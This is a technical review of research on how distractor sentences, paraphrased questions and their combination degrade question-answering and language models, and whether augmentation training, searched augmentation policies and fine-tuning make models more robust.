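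Chroma tested distractors with only one needle per question, chosen for its high similarity to the question so that models would find it easily without distractors. The experiment therefore can't show whether distractors do more damage when the needle is less similar to the question.

### Words that favour different answers

Single words can also pull a model towards an answer when there is no passage. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) begins with a prompt about a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because its training data linked him more strongly with the record label.

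To measure such effects in 1,066 questions about scientists, they blanked out one keyword at a time by replacing its internal vector with an average one, and recorded how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. Blanking a keyword shifted the preference by an average of 0.45 (in log-likelihood per token) when the model's original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. Right answers depended on single words just as much as wrong ones did, so heavy dependence on one word is not a sign of an error.

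The wrong answers differed more from the right ones in whether the keywords agreed. Two keywords favoured opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. This resembles a combined item, where some of the question's words point to the answer sentence and others to the distractor. But the associations here came from training, so the result is weak evidence of how a model compares two sentences it is given. The same method could be used on combined items. If blanking the words that a question shares only with the distractor restored the right answer, that would be good evidence that those words caused the error.

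### Harm without any overlap

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They put short texts in front of prompts that a model can complete from memory, then measured the change in the right answer's logit, the raw score that a model gives a possible next word before turning scores into probabilities. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", and the right answer is "Berlin". The column of shared words is this report's addition.

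| Text placed before the prompt | Content words shared with the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | 2 | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 1 | +1.8 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | 2 | −2.6 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | 0 | −2.3 |
| Calculator. | 0 | −0.2 |

Word matching does not predict the effects of the sentences about computers and Paris. The sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about Germany does, though it shares nothing with the prompt. The sentence about Paris shares a word with the prompt and names another city, but it raises the score, probably because it serves as an example of the task.

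The pattern appears in more than one example. Kukreja and colleagues also used paragraphs of about 100 tokens, rejecting any that contained the subject, the answer or a word close in meaning to the answer. These paragraphs lowered the right answer's logit by 0.5 to 1.9 in all five models tested, and its lead over the strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.3. Short unrelated sentences lowered the logit in four models and raised it in Qwen2.5-7B.

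A lower logit doesn't always change the answer. The study measured accuracy losses on four tasks in which some of the added text is on the same subject as the question and may share words with it. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 66% to 38% on school maths problems when an irrelevant sentence was added. However, Kukreja and colleagues also used the unrelated texts to study attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point of prediction. In each model, they identified about ten heads whose support for the right answer weakened. Preventing these heads from reading the added context recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average over the four tasks. Part of that loss therefore seems to come from a mechanism that doesn't depend on shared words.

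In another of their experiments, shared words mattered more. Some heads copy words from earlier text into the prediction. If a text contains "located Sweden" and the prompt ends with "located", these heads promote "Sweden". When the researchers replaced only the earlier matching word, the heads promoted the copied word just 7 to 26% as strongly. A distractor can thus promote its wrong answer without sharing any words with the question, but a shared word just before that answer makes the effect much stronger.

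All of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the logits were measured while the models completed short prompts rather than read a passage.

### Unfamiliar wording, length, position and memory

Reworded text might cause errors simply because it is strange. PerturbAnswer's "repudiated to signature" is hard to read regardless of which words it shares with the question. But BERT lost less than 2 points on fragments like "was located San Francisco", which is even stranger. The evidence from random word replacement is less clear. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of a passage's words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, such as "forces" with "troops", errors rose more than they did with ordinary paraphrases. However, the replacements preserved the meaning in only 65% of the passages that people checked, so lost meaning may be the reason.

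Chroma's results show that length matters in long prompts. It probably matters less in SQuAD-sized passages, since Wu and colleagues found no relation between passage length and errors. Length also can't easily explain why a distractor does more harm after synonyms replace words in the answer sentence, because the passage stays about the same length.

The same argument applies to position, though position has had only small effects on models that weren't trained on distractors. In Maharana and Bansal's tests with the AddAnswerPosition distractor, RoBERTa's F1 was 66.52 with the distractor at the start of the passage, 67.84 at the end and 68.91 at a random place. Chroma found no notable difference among its eleven needle positions.

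Memorization is harder to rule out for large language models tested on public questions. A model that has memorized a question may not recall the answer when the question is reworded, and the check with 30 newly written questions is too imprecise to exclude this. Memorization can't explain Chroma's results, because Chroma's researchers wrote the needles by hand to avoid this problem.

### A control that varies only the overlap

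To separate these explanations, a test needs distractors that have the same length, topic, position and wrong answer, and differ only in the words they share with the question. The test also has to vary the answer sentence's word overlap with the question independently of the distractors' overlap. Using invented people and places would rule out memorized answers.

Suppose the question is "Which engineer designed the harbour bridge?" and the right answer is Mara Lind. Every sentence below has ten words.

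| Sentence | Content words shared with the question |
|---|---|
| Answer, high overlap: "Mara Lind was the engineer who designed the harbour bridge." | 4 |
| Answer, low overlap: "Mara Lind drew up the plans for the port's bridge." | 1 |
| Distractor, high overlap: "Tomas Reve was the engineer who designed the harbour tunnel." | 3 |
| Distractor, low overlap: "Tomas Reve drew up the plans for the port's tunnel." | 0 |
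| Filler: "The port's cranes stood idle for most of that winter." | 0 |

Each answer sentence would appear once with each distractor and once with the filler, which makes six conditions. The filler follows Kukreja and colleagues, who compared their unrelated prefixes both with no added text and with neutral text of the same length. Much of the apparent loss of support for the right answer shrank when they compared against neutral text, so part of the loss came from adding any text at all.

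The explanations predict different results:

- If models match words, most of the errors should occur when the low-overlap answer meets the high-overlap distractor, where the overlap difference is −2. The two conditions in which both sentences have high overlap or both have low overlap should be about equally hard, because the difference is +1 in each.
- If unfamiliar wording is to blame, the low-overlap answer sentence should cost about the same number of points whatever accompanies it.
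- If any added text does harm, the filler should lower scores about as much as the distractors, compared with a passage that has no added sentence.
- If models are drawn to any plausible name, both distractors should do equal harm, and more than the filler.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the six conditions would show how much each contributes. Researchers could also start by sorting a model's existing errors on the altered SQuAD passages by overlap difference. This wouldn't require a new experiment, because the overlap difference depends only on the text.

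## Does training on the separate perturbations protect against the combination?

If RoBERTa fails on combined items because it never learned to handle either change, training on each change separately should also help with the combination. Maharana and Bansal tested this by adding an equal number of altered items to SQuAD 2.0's training data. A third of these had one distractor (AddSentDiverse), a third had a reworded question (PerturbQuestion) and a third had synonyms in the answer sentence (PerturbAnswer). No training item had more than one change, but the retrained model did far better on both combinations, as the F1 scores in the table show.

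| Test items | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained on the three separate changes too |
|---|---|---|
| One distractor, synonyms in the answer sentence | 50.71 | 84.37 |
| Two distractors, reworded question | 31.56 | 78.91 |
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 76.14 |
| Distractor containing the right answer (AddAnswerPosition) | 68.91 | 80.87 |
| Answer sentence removed, distractor added (InvalidateAnswer) | 77.75 | 71.62 |

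The retrained model's scores on the combination look too high to be explained by its having learned to cope with each change alone. Its 84.37 is higher than the 81.17 that RoBERTa scored on unaltered passages before retraining, and a false sentence and some clumsy synonyms shouldn't make a passage easier to understand. The retrained model also scored 2.8 points higher with two distractors and a reworded question than with the two distractors alone.

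### Did the model learn to recognize the alterations?

PerturbAnswer rewords only the sentence that contains the answer, so an odd phrase like "repudiated to signature" shows where the answer is. It also shows that the question is answerable, which many SQuAD 2.0 questions are not. A model could learn both clues from the PerturbAnswer items in its training data. It could also learn to recognize distractors, since a program builds them all in much the same way. On a combined item, it could then skip the sentence that looks like a distractor and take its answer from the one with odd synonyms.

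Nobody has checked whether the model does this. It would explain a score above 81.17, but a different mix of questions in the combined test would too.

The synonym clue can't explain the result for reworded questions, because those items don't change the answer sentence. The distractors themselves may help on these items. If the program builds the distractors from the original question, they bring back words that the rewording removed, such as the "country" missing from "Where does Normany exist?"

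The drop on InvalidateAnswer is hard to reconcile with either explanation. The distractor doesn't answer the question, so a model that compared the two should correctly predict that there is no answer, and so should a model that skipped generated sentences. Maharana and Bansal suggest that a distractor is more likely to mislead a model once the real answer is gone. Perhaps the model learned to choose the better of two candidates, which doesn't help when only the distractor is left. But the drop may not be typical of retraining, because another of their retrained models, also trained without InvalidateAnswer items, scored 90.18.

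That model provides better evidence of real transfer. Its training data included distractors and synonyms but no reworded questions, yet its F1 on reworded questions rose from 43.67 to 54.65. Rewording a question doesn't change the passage, so clues in the passage about which sentence to trust can't easily explain the gain.

A direct check would remove the clues by putting synonyms in a random sentence as well as the answer sentence, and by having people write the test distractors. If the score on combined items stayed high, the model would have learned more than the patterns produced by the programs that made its training data.

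### What the extra training costs

Maharana and Bansal also trained RoBERTa on all six methods. They paired each original training item with one altered version, choosing the method at random.

| Test items | SQuAD, before | SQuAD, after | NewsQA, before | NewsQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.17 | 78.83 | 58.40 | 58.08 |
| One distractor | 65.50 | 68.00 | 51.47 | 61.13 |
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 79.44 | 48.31 | 62.31 |
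| AddAnswerPosition | 68.91 | 80.16 | 49.20 | 56.90 |
| InvalidateAnswer | 77.75 | 91.41 | 24.03 | 67.57 |
| Reworded question | 43.67 | 60.91 | 36.76 | 44.99 |
| Synonyms in the answer sentence | 71.97 | 76.42 | 59.08 | 60.74 |

Scores improved on every altered version of the test, but the score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 2.34 points, which matters for a system that will mostly receive ordinary questions.

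The table also suggests that the model learned clues that identify distractors. After training, the NewsQA model does better on articles with one or two distractors than on unaltered articles. On SQuAD, two distractors have become much easier than one. Two distractors made from the same question can be nearly identical, which might give them away. In one published pair, the county of Switzerland is developing "its art periphery" in one sentence and "its home center" in the other.

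Training on AddSentDiverse alone gives some idea of how far resistance to distractors carries over. F1 rose from 45.31 to 76.52 with two distractors, and from 71.97 to 77.28 with synonyms in the answer sentence. It barely changed on reworded questions, from 43.67 to 45.23, and fell to 70.91 on InvalidateAnswer. The paper gives no score for this model on combined items, so it's unclear how much of the 84.37 depends on training on paraphrases.

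### Searching for a better mixture

To avoid the loss on ordinary questions, Maharana and Bansal searched for better mixtures of altered items, which they call policies. Their two search methods, AutoAugment and BayesAugment, follow the same loop:

1. Choose a policy.
2. Use it to alter the training data, and add the results to the originals.
3. Train a question-answering model on the enlarged data.
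4. Measure the model's F1 on a development set. This score is the reward.
5. Use the reward to choose the next policy.

AutoAugment, which Cubuk and colleagues developed for images, uses a small neural network to generate policies. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to favor choices that led to high rewards. Here, a policy has three entries, each with a distractor method or none, a paraphrase method or none, and a probability. For each training item, the program picks one entry at random and applies it with its probability. The best policy for SQuAD used AddSentDiverse at 0.2, InvalidateAnswer at 0.4 and AddAnswerPosition at 0.2, so about 27% of the items gained an altered copy.

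BayesAugment keeps all twelve altered versions on its list and searches only for their probabilities. The twelve probabilities form a point $x$, and $f(x)$ is the F1 that a model would reach after training on that mixture. A Gaussian process estimates $f$ from the runs so far. It assumes that the scores of any set of mixtures follow a joint normal distribution, usually with similar mixtures expected to have similar scores. For an untried mixture, it gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$. The program next tries the mixture with the highest upper confidence bound,

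$$U(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\, s(x),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain mixtures. Suppose $\kappa$ is 2, one mixture has a predicted score of 81.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 81.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their bounds are 81.6 and 82.0, so the program tries the second, which has a lower predicted score but more room to surprise.

AutoAugment took more than 1,000 rounds and up to six days, even though it used a smaller version of RoBERTa. BayesAugment used the full model and took at most 100 rounds, or 36 to 48 hours on two graphics cards. It used about a tenth of AutoAugment's computing resources.

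### Gains on ordinary questions

The next table gives F1 on unaltered test questions, which are separate from the ones that supplied the rewards.

| Training data and test | No altered items | All methods equally | AutoAugment | BayesAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, tested on SQuAD | 80.64 | 78.42 | 81.06 | 80.88 |
| NewsQA, tested on NewsQA | 57.02 | 57.21 | 59.09 | 57.63 |
| SQuAD, tested on NewsQA | 44.95 | 46.30 | 46.82 | 48.95 |
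| SQuAD, tested on TriviaQA | 36.01 | 37.83 | 37.88 | 40.99 |

Both searches avoid the loss on SQuAD, but they improve scores there by less than half a point. BayesAugment helps much more when the test uses a different kind of text, with gains of 4.0 points on NewsQA and 5.0 on TriviaQA. For those tests, the reward came from development questions in the target dataset, so the method needs some labelled questions from the new domain, though it doesn't train on them. In a similar test on German, Russian and Turkish questions translated into English, BayesAugment gained 1.5 to 2.2 points.

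### What the learned policies chose

The best BayesAugment policy for SQuAD gave every pairing of a distractor with a paraphrase a probability of zero. It used only InvalidateAnswer (1.0), PerturbAnswer (0.61) and AddSentDiverse (0.29). The policy for training on SQuAD and answering NewsQA questions gave two pairs a probability of 1.0: PerturbAnswer with AddSentDiverse, and PerturbAnswer with AddAnswerPosition. The policy for TriviaQA used all six pairs, with probabilities from 0.12 to 0.49.

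The zeros don't show that combined items are useless for training. The reward was F1 on unaltered questions, so a pair that only made the model more robust would not have raised it. The best SQuAD policy beat training without altered items by only 0.54 points on the development set. With such a small gain and at most 100 rounds to set twelve probabilities, other mixtures may have been about as good.

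Maharana and Bansal also tested the SQuAD-to-NewsQA model on altered news articles. The model's training data contained one of the pairs in this test, but no news articles.

| NewsQA test items | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 48.36 | 49.73 |
| One distractor | 42.39 | 49.54 |
| Synonyms in the answer sentence | 39.95 | 45.52 |
| Both | 35.08 | 43.63 |

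The joint drop shrinks from 13.3 points to 6.1. These scores are more believable than those on SQuAD, because no altered set scores higher than the unaltered one and the combined items are still the hardest. The single distractor now does almost no harm, but the combined score is 1.7 points below the additive expectation, so the model still has some trouble with the combination despite having trained on it. This experiment can't show transfer from the separate perturbations to the combination, but it shows that the protection carries over to a different kind of text.

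### Retraining on fitted attacks

Cao and colleagues replaced varying shares of BERT's SQuAD training items with TASA versions. With a suitable share, BERT did better on TASA items and lost little on ordinary questions. It also did better on AddSent, which was not part of its training.

About half of the TASA items made to attack BERT contain both edits, so training on such items largely prepares BERT for the combination it will face. The improvement on AddSent is more interesting, but TASA and AddSent both put the distractor at the end of the passage, so BERT could have learned to give less weight to the last sentence, as the 2018 model did after training on AddSent. Moving the distractor would test this.

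The paper also doesn't report whether the attack was run again on the retrained model. The retrained model might do better on the old items simply because they were made to fool the original one. A new attack would show how much of the weakness remains.

### From single changes to all five in exam questions

Zhu and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for a large language model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU and ARC-Challenge training questions, using both the originals and versions that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten with each of five kinds of change applied separately. The altered test questions had all five changes at once.

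Accuracy improved by about 2% on average, a modest gain given that the five changes together had lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU by about 12 points. Some of the gain may also have come from the original training questions, since the paper reports no model fine-tuned on those alone. Still, the experiment does test whether training on the separate changes helps with the combination, and the gain was far smaller than RoBERTa's 34 points. The two tests differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the smaller gain is that GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites leave fewer mechanical clues than synonym lists and grammar rules do.

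### Training language models to ignore distractors

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models against much longer and more varied distractors than a single false sentence. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore unrelated tasks hidden in a prompt, such as a competition maths problem. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate about 5,100 good replies, and direct preference optimization to teach them to prefer the good reply in each of 1,500 pairs of good and bad replies.

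With hidden tasks in the prompts, Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU rose from 4.5% to 55.8% after fine-tuning on good replies, to only 4.9% after preference training alone, and to 57.8% after both. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained only 8.8 points on the same test. The training and test distractors came from the same categories, so a model could succeed by learning to recognize those categories.

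In another study, *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning did harm when they tested Qwen3-4B on eleven tasks with distractors written to resemble each question.

| Training | Average score with distractors |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers | 31.5 |
| The same, with a reward for finding the helpful information | 33.4 |

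Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result of fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The extra reward added only 1.9 points here. It is still a sensible idea for combined items, because it favours reasoning that uses the relevant evidence, while a reward for the answer alone also favours lucky guesses.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) provides direct evidence that protection can be narrow. In systems that look up documents before answering, models trained with distractor documents became more robust to the same kind of noise. They didn't necessarily become more robust when the system supplied 20 documents instead of 5, or skipped the step that sorts documents by relevance.

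Training on more varied distractors may not solve this. In maths problems with irrelevant context, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training on hard distractors worked better than training on a mixture of difficulties, including on problems unlike those in training. *Back to the Question* (2026) instead trained a vision-language model to give the same distribution of answers with and without distractors. It used 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 distractors in training and up to 5 in testing. When the prompt identified the target, accuracy rose by 15.4 to 16.8 points at every number tested, including 3 and 5, which the model had not trained on. Transfer to a new number of distractors is a smaller step than transfer to a new combination of perturbations.

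### Training for consistent answers

Other studies train models to give the same answer however a question is worded. *RoParQ* (2025) scores models on how steady their accuracy is across wordings, and its training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 2.186 to 2.629. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B failed less often across equivalent wordings after fine-tuning on difficult paraphrases. Neither result involves distractors.

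In a system that looks up documents, though, a paraphrase can bring distractors with it. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that rewording a query often led the system to retrieve different documents. The model then gets new wording and new surrounding text together, much as it does in a combined item. The study uses reinforcement learning to reward similar answers across the wordings. Similarity alone isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording.

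### Has anyone tested unseen combinations since 2025?

None of these newer studies trains a language model on distractors and paraphrases separately and then tests it on both together. *TESTNAV* (2026) notes that several widely used robustness benchmarks for images, language and code apply each family of changes separately.

The closest recent work is on programming. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on instructions with changes to characters, words or whole sentences, separately and in combination. They trained 198 versions and tested each on 26 altered test sets, so some versions must have faced combinations that were new to them. Training on altered instructions usually reduced the harm from the changes by around 4 to 6%, and usually lowered ordinary performance by 1 to 3% compared with training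 on unaltered instructions. These overall figures don't separate familiar combinations from new ones, and none of the changes is a distractor.

Good performance on separate tasks doesn't always carry over to their combination. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), small language models learned simple skills separately and reached 100% on each. Retraining each skill with distractors taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to keep using it when the prompt contained irrelevant text. But when a task required two skills together, the model's average success rate was 0.5%. Combining skills is probably harder than handling a paraphrase and a distractor in the same question, because the model has to carry out both skills rather than just find the same answer as before.
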